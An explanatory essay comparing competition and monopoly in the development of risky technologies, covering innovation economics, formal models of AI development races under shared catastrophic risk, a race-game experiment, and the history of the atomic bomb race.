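# Competition or Monopoly in the Race for Transformative Technologies: AI, Nuclear Energy and Weapons, Gene Editing and Longevity Research

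## Competition, monopoly and exclusive control: the terms and the economics

Some technologies could bring both very large benefits and very large dangers. Nuclear fission made both power stations and bombs possible. Gene editing, which alters the DNA of living cells, may cure inherited diseases but may also harm people who are not yet born. Drugs that slow ageing would change how long people live, and artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most human work would change how they spend their time. Writers often call such technologies transformative. Several developers usually pursue the same one at the same time, and people disagree about whether that is good.

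The disagreement is about rivalry and ownership. Defenders of rivalry hold that competing developers produce good and safe versions of a technology sooner, because each fears losing customers or prestige to the others. Critics answer that the same fear leads developers to skip tests and release too early. The dispute over ownership arises when one developer finds a way to make the technology safe. Some people hold that keeping the safe version exclusive defeats its purpose, since everyone else carries on with the dangerous one. Their opponents reply that without exclusivity nobody would pay for the safety work, and that spreading the knowledge may spread the danger too.

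### Terms

A race is a contest in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second, as when two newspapers chase the same scoop. Two bakeries on one street compete without being in a race, because a bakery gains little by having its bread ready first.

Monopoly means that a single developer controls a technology, whether through law, secrecy, cost or merger. The only water company in a town is an example. A moat is a lasting barrier that keeps rivals from offering the same thing, such as a soft-drink maker's secret recipe. Patents can be moats, and so can exclusive licences (permission to use a patent, given to only one firm) and rules that only established firms can meet. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one who causes it, such as the noise of a neighbour's party. Safety technology is any device, method or body of knowledge whose main use is to make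 a dangerous technology less likely to do harm.

Race and monopoly are not opposites. Firms often race precisely because the winner gets a monopoly, at least for a while.

### Who innovates more

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether monopolists or competing firms produce more new technology, and they disagree partly because they have compared different situations.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how much an invention adds to its inventor's profits. If a monopolist earns 60 from an old product and an invention would raise the profit from that market to 100, the monopolist gains only 40, because the new profit replaces the old one. A newcomer with no existing profit gains the whole 100, so research that costs 70 is worthwhile only for the newcomer. Economists call this the replacement effect. These figures are illustrative,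 but Arrow proved the general result for inventions that cut production costs. The difference between the newcomer's gain and the monopolist's is largest for radical inventions, where it equals the monopolist's entire old profit.

Arrow's proof assumes that only the monopolist can invent in a monopolised market, and that an inventor in a competitive market can collect royalties from every user. Arrow granted that a monopolist may in practice be better able to keep the gains from an invention, which would offset some of the disincentive to invent.

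The answer can reverse when outsiders can also make the invention. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist who knows that a newcomer will make the invention if he does not. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) set out the logic in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. If the newcomer gets an invention that is not good enough to drive the old firm out, the two firms share the market and undercut each other. The newcomer then earns, say, 45 and the old monopolist 30, so the newcomer will spend up to 45 on the research. The monopolist will spend up to 70, because he earns 100 if he gets the invention and 30 if the newcomer does. Two competing firms together earn less than one monopolist unless they collude perfectly, so the monopolist has more to lose from entry than the newcomer has to gain.

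Norbäck et al. (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery with showing that a firm may develop a "sleeping patent", one that it never uses, merely to protect its market. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist may therefore develop a better product quickly but never sell it, whereas Arrow's is slow to develop one. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result depends on owners being unable to sell their patents. If owners can sell them, the more efficient inventor always wins the race, and either firm may then buy the other's patent, so production still ends up as a monopoly.

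The older argument for big firms comes from Joseph Schumpeter. Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* (2012) recounts that Schumpeter traced the most conspicuous economic progress to large concerns, thought them better able to finance research, and regarded temporary market power as the reward that makes innovation worth its cost. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, a modern restatement from the US policy institute ITIF, adds that a firm with market power is more willing to risk tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on a new product because it is more confident of earning the money back. But Schumpeter also wrote, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, of "spectacular prizes" that go to a small minority and spur on a large majority who overrate their own chances. This describes a race in which many firms compete for market power that only the winners get.

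Shapiro argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are therefore compatible. Arrow was concerned with what a firm already has before it innovates, while Schumpeter was concerned with what it can keep afterwards. A firm has the most reason to invest when it can both win sales and keep them. In 2004 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission cited the lack of any general causal link between competition and innovation when the agency decided not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms pursuing enzyme therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Shapiro thinks that regulators should presume harm when the only two research rivals in an area merge, unless the firms can show that the merger would improve their research or let them keep more of the rewards from that research.

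The best-known empirical study of how competition affects innovation is Aghion, Bloom and colleagues' *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They followed 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994, across 17 industries. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting rose with competition, peaked where margins were around 5%, and then fell, forming an upside-down U. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also used privatisations, the European single market and the rulings of the British competition authority as outside shocks to competition, and found a similar curve.

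Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. Firms that are level with each other earn little, so they innovate to get ahead. A firm that has fallen behind gains little from catching up if fierce competition will then wipe out the profit. When competition is weak, firms in most industries are level and the motive to get ahead dominates, but very strong competition leaves more industries with a leader and a follower that has little reason to innovate.

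The curve remains contested. Shapiro thinks it has not held up well. He objects that industries this broad are nothing like real markets, and that the underlying model wrongly equates more competition with more imitation. Griffith and Van Reenen think it has held up reasonably well, though Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper and so is hardly neutral. They also report one study that found innovation fell as competition increased in the United States and another that found it rose in Spain. They conclude that the relationship is, on average, more positive than negative. The claim that competition speeds innovation therefore has decent support, with exceptions where rivals copy too easily or have fallen too far behind.

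Technical progress can be faster than is efficient, even when it harms no one. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert compared a planned economy, a pure monopoly and competition for patents in a theoretical model. Monopoly made progress slower than is efficient, while competition for patents could make it too fast if the economy had ample resources. None of this work measures safety, and patent counts don't separate safety improvements, such as better brakes, from performance improvements, such as faster engines.

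### When buyers reward safety

Whether competition makes products safer depends largely on who would be harmed and whether the buyer can foresee the harm. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), an article by OpenAI staff, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which people would not pay much for. This is an easy case because the driver bears the danger and would soon notice it.

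Suppose a safety feature adds $10 to the cost of a product and prevents $30 of expected harm. A buyer who would bear all of that harm, and knows it, will pay up to $30 more for the safer product. The first firm to add the feature takes customers from the others, which then have to follow. This is a race to the top, in which developers compete on safety and one firm's higher standard leads the rest to raise theirs.

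If the feature and the total harm stay the same but 25 of the 30 falls on strangers, the buyer will pay at most 5 extra for a feature that costs 10. Firms then lose money or customers by adding the feature and gain by dropping it. Each developer lowers its safety effort because the others do or might, which is a race to the bottom.

Hidden and rare harms have much the same effect as harms to outsiders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that consumers cannot directly judge the safety of aviation software, and that complex machine-learning systems pose similar difficulties. Buyers can learn about a product's risks from accidents after its release, but this is a poor way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible risks. Courts can make firms pay for harm to outsiders, but a firm cannot pay more than it has, so it may still give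 too little weight to the largest disasters.

Many products can harm both their users and other people. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. A driver's concern for his own safety also protects pedestrians, but only up to the level of safety he wants to pay for.

A monopolist would not add the feature in the second example either, since he has no more reason than anyone else to spend 10 for a return of 5. Askell and colleagues also expect a firm that can shut out future competitors to face weaker market pressure for safety. A race adds time pressure, because testing takes months and a company that spends them may lose. If one company cuts its testing, its chances rise and its rivals' chances fall, so the rivals cut their testing too. They all end up with about the same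 chances as before but more dangerous products, and in the extreme case winning is barely worth it. This can happen even when the racers endanger only themselves, since a contestant may prefer extra risk to certain defeat, but externalities make it much worse.

Drug companies also care about being first, yet they do not race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear much of the cost of their failures, which has raised the "bottom" to a tolerable level. They also concede that their argument needs at least a moderate first-mover advantage, meaning extra profit or power from arriving before rivals. Sometimes there is no such advantage, because latecomers can use the pioneer's research and know more about the market and the rules they will face.

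### Five factors that favour cooperation

Companies in a race to the bottom might all prefer a safer contest, but none wants to be careful alone. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, one of the competing companies, analyse this as a game between two developers. A developer cooperates by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level and defects by letting it slip. The companies still compete in everything else. That distinction matters because some failures to cooperate are good for the public, such as a price war that hurts the firms but gives their customers lower prices.

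Let *p* be a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperating is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Five things can tip this inequality towards cooperation. The examples come mainly from OpenAI.

| Factor | Change in the formula | Meaning | Example |
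|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Each company expects the others to be careful | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Everyone gains more if all are careful | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms meet to exchange methods |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A careful company loses little if a rival is careless | EU rules keep electronics with lead solder off the market, so a maker who still uses it cannot undercut the others there |
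| Low advantage | *c* falls | A careless company gains little over careful rivals | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Everyone loses more if all are careless | One nuclear accident damages trust in the whole industry |

In an invented example with *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4, a company does better by defecting, whatever its rival does. A fine that cuts *c* to 9 makes cooperation the better choice, but only for a company that is more than 80% sure its rival will cooperate. If both companies then learn that mutual carelessness would be a disaster, and *d* falls to 1, that threshold drops to 50%.

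Trust can spiral in either direction, since a company that sees its rival's trust rise or fall has reason to respond in kind. A close contest makes matters worse because a small cut in safety can then decide who wins, and at least one formal model of dangerous races has the same result. Repeated dealings help, because a company that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. The game is simplified in that it allows only two choices and assumes that each company understands what the other is doing. Real companies may neglect safety without deciding to, and outsiders may be unable to tell, so in practice trust often depends on whether anyone can check what a company is doing. The five factors are not specific to AI and can also be applied to a weapons programme or a reactor builder.

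### Should anyone own the safe version?

There are three main arguments for exclusivity. The first is that safety research is expensive, and, as Arrow observed, nobody has a commercial reason to produce knowledge that everyone may use free of charge. A patent or a trade secret lets the developer charge for the safe version, which gives firms a reason to compete on safety. The second is that an explanation of how to make a dangerous technology safe may reveal how to build it or how to defeat the safeguard, in which case it is better that few people have it. The third is that a secure lead gives the leader time. Askell and colleagues point out that in a race without a finish line, the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. This third argument only works if the leader is careful and uses the time for safety.

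The case against exclusivity starts from the same passage in Arrow. Passing knowledge on costs very little, so any price on it shuts out people who could have used it, and inventors profit from owning knowledge only to the extent that others underuse it. With an ordinary product, the loss is some forgone benefit, but developers who cannot get a safety technology may carry on with the unsafe version, and the harm they do can fall on anybody, including the owner's own customers. The objection is much weaker if they would stop instead. Exclusivity can also slow improvement. *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* counts weaker competition to improve a patented technology among the social costs of the patent, and Arrow thought that restricting access to basic research makes all later invention less efficient. The money for research does not have to come from users. Arrow concluded that governments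 or other nonprofit bodies would have to finance research if society was to get enough of it, and noted that governments already played a large part in agriculture and medicine.

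## What models and an experiment say about racing under a shared danger

Askell and colleagues' two-company game takes its payoffs as given, whereas formal models of technology races derive them from how fast each developer moves, how dangerous the technology is and what winning is worth. Most of these models were built with AI in mind, although little of the mathematics is specific to it. In most of them, one developer's disaster ruins the others as well.

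### More racers, more information, more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

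The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters. Safety can lower a team's score by at most one point, so skimping on it seldom changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but nearly always can when they range from 0 to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Take first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this close to the AI research of the time, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. If a team lowers *s* by a sliver, its chance of winning rises by that sliver divided by *μ*, and a win in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* equal teams is one case in *n*. Gain and cost balance when *s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, which gives

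*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to be the winner whose carelessness matters, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

Information usually adds to the danger. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for *μ* = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
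|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up allows a safety level of 0.3.

There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and *μ* are both low. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

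The result about information rests on the strong assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added luck to a two-player version of the model. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how reliably a lead turns into a win. At zero, each player wins half the time whatever it does, and at infinity, the higher score always wins, as in the original model.

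When capabilities are public, players who discover that they are almost level cut corners to get an edge, while those who discover that they are far apart compete less. If luck dominates, the race is perfectly safe whatever the players know, because nobody gains enough from cutting corners to justify the risk. As decisiveness rises, secrecy is at first more dangerous than public knowledge, because players who cannot tell where they stand keep taking risks. Public knowledge becomes more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities seems to help, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

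Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed the model so that the loser's carelessness could cause disasters too. This makes weaker players more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose. But each player also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and relies more on the other's, and this effect is larger. They therefore suggest concentrating on the most capable developers in such cases, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them.

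### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In the models so far, the only drawback of safety is lost speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must also divide scarce resources between the two. They are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and with less safety work behind it.

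When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. The reason, Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to a firm if all goes well, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, whether or not it raced. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, even the winner can expect only 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every firm would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that stays out while three others race expects −60. If joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning and raises the chance of catastrophe to 65%, it expects 0.35 × 0.25 × 100 − 0.65 × 100, or about −56,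 so it joins.

The critical number also matters for policies that restrict computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk reverses at that number. With few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

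*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gets a bleaker result from a model in which waiting has value but the winner takes all. The second firm to deploy AGI has no chance of controlling it, so even a small chance of deploying it safely is better than coming second. This creates a "suicide region", where firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

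### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Releasing a product also shows its maker and everyone else whether it is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this in *AI Safety and Competition* with two firms and two periods. Each firm has an AI system that may be unsafe. It can release the system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it but pays for part of the harm. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the later market. Choi and colleagues assume that an immediate release loses money on average, which gives firms a reason to wait.

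If private tests are perfect, firms learn nothing extra from an early release, and two firms acting as one would both wait. If they compete, both may release immediately because each wants to be first. Similar technology makes this worse, because being first is most valuable when both systems turn out to be safe, and systems built in the same way are more likely to be safe or unsafe together.

Poor tests and identical technology can produce the opposite problem. Each firm can learn from a rival's release without releasing anything itself, so each would like the other to go first. Two firms acting as one would both release early and learn from the results, whereas if they compete, only one of them may release early, or neither.

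In the general case, the effect of competition depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. At low risk, competition causes premature release. At higher risk, it makes firms release early less often than would maximize their joint profit. At very high risk, nobody releases early, with or without competition. When the harm to society is large, it is usually best for society if neither firm releases early, so hesitation that reduces the firms' profit may benefit everyone else.

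Sometimes waiting and releasing early are both equilibria, and firms release early only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fear of missing out. They think it may justify direct regulation, because changing the size of the first-mover advantage would not easily remove it.

A monopolist does not necessarily choose the right moment either. Its timing matches the public interest only if the share of the harm it pays for equals its profit's share of the combined benefit to itself and its customers. If customers gain 20 and the firm earns 10, for instance, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. If it pays for less, it has a reason to release too early even without a rival.

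### When rivals can slow down together

The models above mostly allow one decision, or one per period, whereas real developers watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, between a full stop and a maximum. Safety knowledge advances in the background at a steady speed below that maximum. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. Pacing means holding capability back so that safety can keep up, which in this model means keeping the two exactly level.

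Two thresholds separate the possible outcomes. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed.

- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below 0.5, racing is worth it even for the two firms together. Permanent pacing from a level start cannot last.
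- A firm facing a rival that always races gives up growth of (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 while it slows down. When the danger is above 1, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so mutual racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, because the result depends on how the other responds.

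Faster safety progress, a higher risk and more patient firms each make pacing more attractive. But an agreement can come too late. If safety is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's capabilities only when a product comes out, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the others react. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, pacing remains possible however long the delay, but any delay makes mutual racing possible too, at least under the weaker definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case.

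This seems to contradict the "suicide region", where greater danger did not deter anybody. The difference comes largely from what second place is worth. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn money throughout and can respond to each other's moves. In the "suicide region" model, whoever comes second loses all control of the technology and so has nothing to protect by waiting.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, though never earlier than a monopolist would have stopped. If firms are slow to detect a stop, there are equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is rational and not the kind that never stops. The firms always race to disaster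 when trust is low and rarely do when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for it, but even faster detection makes stopping work again.

### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much the race matters. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes their AI more powerful. The model starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three. Half of that value is a commercial prize that a company is more likely to win if it arrives early.

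Cutting capability research delays arrival by less than one might expect. If *x* is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research and *T* the number of months until arrival, Gan's formula with his chosen numbers is

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)

At *x* = 50 the square root is 1 and *T* is 18 months. At *x* = 25 the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side is about 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving the research share adds only about four months because quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, and computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company has much better equipment when it reaches the later stages.

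Delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates month by month. At the assumed rate, one more year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means the companies spend longer at each stage, and having a dangerous model in use is itself a risk.

Gan then asks how far the danger must fall for a company to accept one more month of delay. The danger is measured as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the period. Under a common rule that limits all three companies at once, a fall of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because it just makes up for getting the money later. A racing company would need a fall of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the required fall from 0.25 to 0.75 points, and its fear of losing the prize adds the other 7.5.

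| Situation | Research share | Months to arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Restraint by one company achieves much less than the common rule. If only one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. At Gan's baseline, rivals do not respond to small acts of restraint, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. This is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that a committed firm slows its competitors.

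All these figures assume that companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If every company had to spend 25%, a common rule would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 4.1%, but it would still be 53.6% if the companies raced, partly because they would raise their research share to 75%. Gan finds that racing also offsets part of the gain when safety research becomes more productive. If that research yields a quarter more knowledge per month, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the companies speed up. The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

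The result on openness bears directly on ownership. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, they would all work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, which would end the contest. Each company would also take into account all the danger its research adds, because its work would advance everyone's technology. The companies would then slow down to the pace of the common rule, even without that rule. Gan lists three ways in which reality falls short: companies publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

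In Gan's model, openness slows the race by weakening the motive to do research, the effect that worried Arrow. This is a gain in the model because slower progress is safer. The same effect would be a loss in a field where the danger is small and the benefits are urgent. The result also concerns openness about capability findings, so it does not show what would happen if companies published only their safety methods.

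Gan calls these numbers illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the rate of growth in computing power, the 5% for safety and the size of the prize, and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would pick a research share of 50%. He set the productivity of safety research to match another AI Futures Project judgement, that a system of government risk limits would cut the danger to 40%. The model's own contribution is the comparison with a common rule, which depends on all these inputs.

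Some of the comparison holds even when the assumptions change a lot. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, a common rule still cuts it to 3.8%. The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that the contest explains is less stable. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it second closes 39%. In the 25% case, the average of the two orders is 44%. If the racing risk is below about 12%, or the whole period takes less than about 13 months, racing companies do not choose the 50% share, however strong the contest. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

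The common rule is the best one for the companies, but it may not be the best one for the public. The model leaves out what customers would lose by waiting four more years for better AI, and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everybody outside the three companies. Including the first would favor a shorter wait, and including the second would favor a longer one.

### An experiment with human players

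People may not behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a simple race game online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps instead of one, and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which were split if the players tied.

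A player's risk of a setback was proportional to how often they had made unsafe moves. If they made only unsafe moves, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a winner or a tied player faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything that player had earned. The loser kept the small payments from each round.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. The first was that players would choose unsafe moves less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was practically no difference. (They added the 10% group later.) The second was that people who showed a greater taste for risk in a separate task would make more unsafe moves.

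The rules may help to explain the first failure. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player's expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. The maximum risk matters much more to someone who always plays unsafe.

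The more interesting findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that players copied unsafe behaviour. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe move while their rival played safe, being further ahead was instead estimated to raise the odds of an unsafe move.

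The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people careless, because nobody played without a rival. Reckless players risked only their own winnings, whereas in most of the models one company's disaster ruins every company. A shared danger could make people more careful or less so, but the experiment did not test this.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with up to five players, all of them AI language models. The effect of adding competitors varied from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the game, so their moves are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

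### The assumptions behind the results

The formal models assume that being first is worth more than being second, that haste reduces safety, and that a disaster harms the developers themselves. Developers in the models slow down only because of the last assumption. None of the models gives a central role to buyers who reward safety, so they are unlikely to produce a race to the top. They are most useful for dangers that customers cannot see.

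They disagree where their other assumptions differ:

| Result | What it depends on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyone's capability raises the danger (Armstrong and colleagues) | The smallest lead guarantees victory | With more luck, public knowledge is safer than secrecy |
| Firms race for a prize of negative value (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | A catastrophe also ruins firms that stay out | Staying out would be the better choice |
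| Firms wait for each other to release (Choi and colleagues) | Similar systems and poor private tests | With good tests, premature release is the main problem |
| High risk leads to pacing (Fudenberg and Koh) | Rivals quickly see a change of speed and can respond | Racing can persist even at high risk |
| A common rule greatly reduces the danger (Gan) | Safety knowledge grows with time | Delay only prolongs the exposure |

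More racers usually mean more danger in these models, but a monopoly is not necessarily safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone developer would be perfectly careful, but only because it has nobody to beat and no other reason to hurry. The monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* has a reason to hurry because better technology earns more, and it accepts some risk of disaster before it stops. Choi and colleagues' monopolist releases too early if it pays for too little of the harm.

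## Nuclear weapons: a race, a four-year monopoly and shared safety devices

The history of the atomic bomb includes both situations that the models compare, a race and a monopoly. Between 1942 and 1945, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, believed they were racing Germany. The United States had a monopoly from July 1945, when it tested the first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. In the 1960s, the United States had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union how to put a lock on a nuclear weapon.

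### Racing an opponent who had stopped

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that neutrons from one split nucleus might split others in a chain reaction, and tried to keep the idea out of the journals. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. In April 1939, a week after the team's second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project.

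For nearly three years, fear of Germany led to little American work on the bomb. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, but a slow committee with few resources ran the research. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away an important British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Once the Americans took the bomb seriously, they spent $1.8 billion in three years, compared with $15 million in the previous three. They developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb side by side and finished them within three days of each other. Ord thinks they would very probably not have had a bomb during the war without the British programme, so some of the speed came from merging the two programmes rather than from rivalry.

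In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence to support this. He assumed that the Germans were as clever and as well informed as his own side, an assumption that also helped his case for a bigger programme. He was right about what they knew. But at about the same time the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly spare the resources for, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They carried on with small-scale reactor research but dropped out of the race for a bomb just as the United States moved from research to production.

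The Allies found this out slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while other explanations remained possible. In February the Secretary of War told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that followed the Allied armies and searched German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have doubted this until the following spring.

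Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms cannot see each other stop, predicts this kind of delay but does not explain why the work continued afterwards. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left in December 1944 because he had joined only to deter Hitler. Groves had told him months earlier that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

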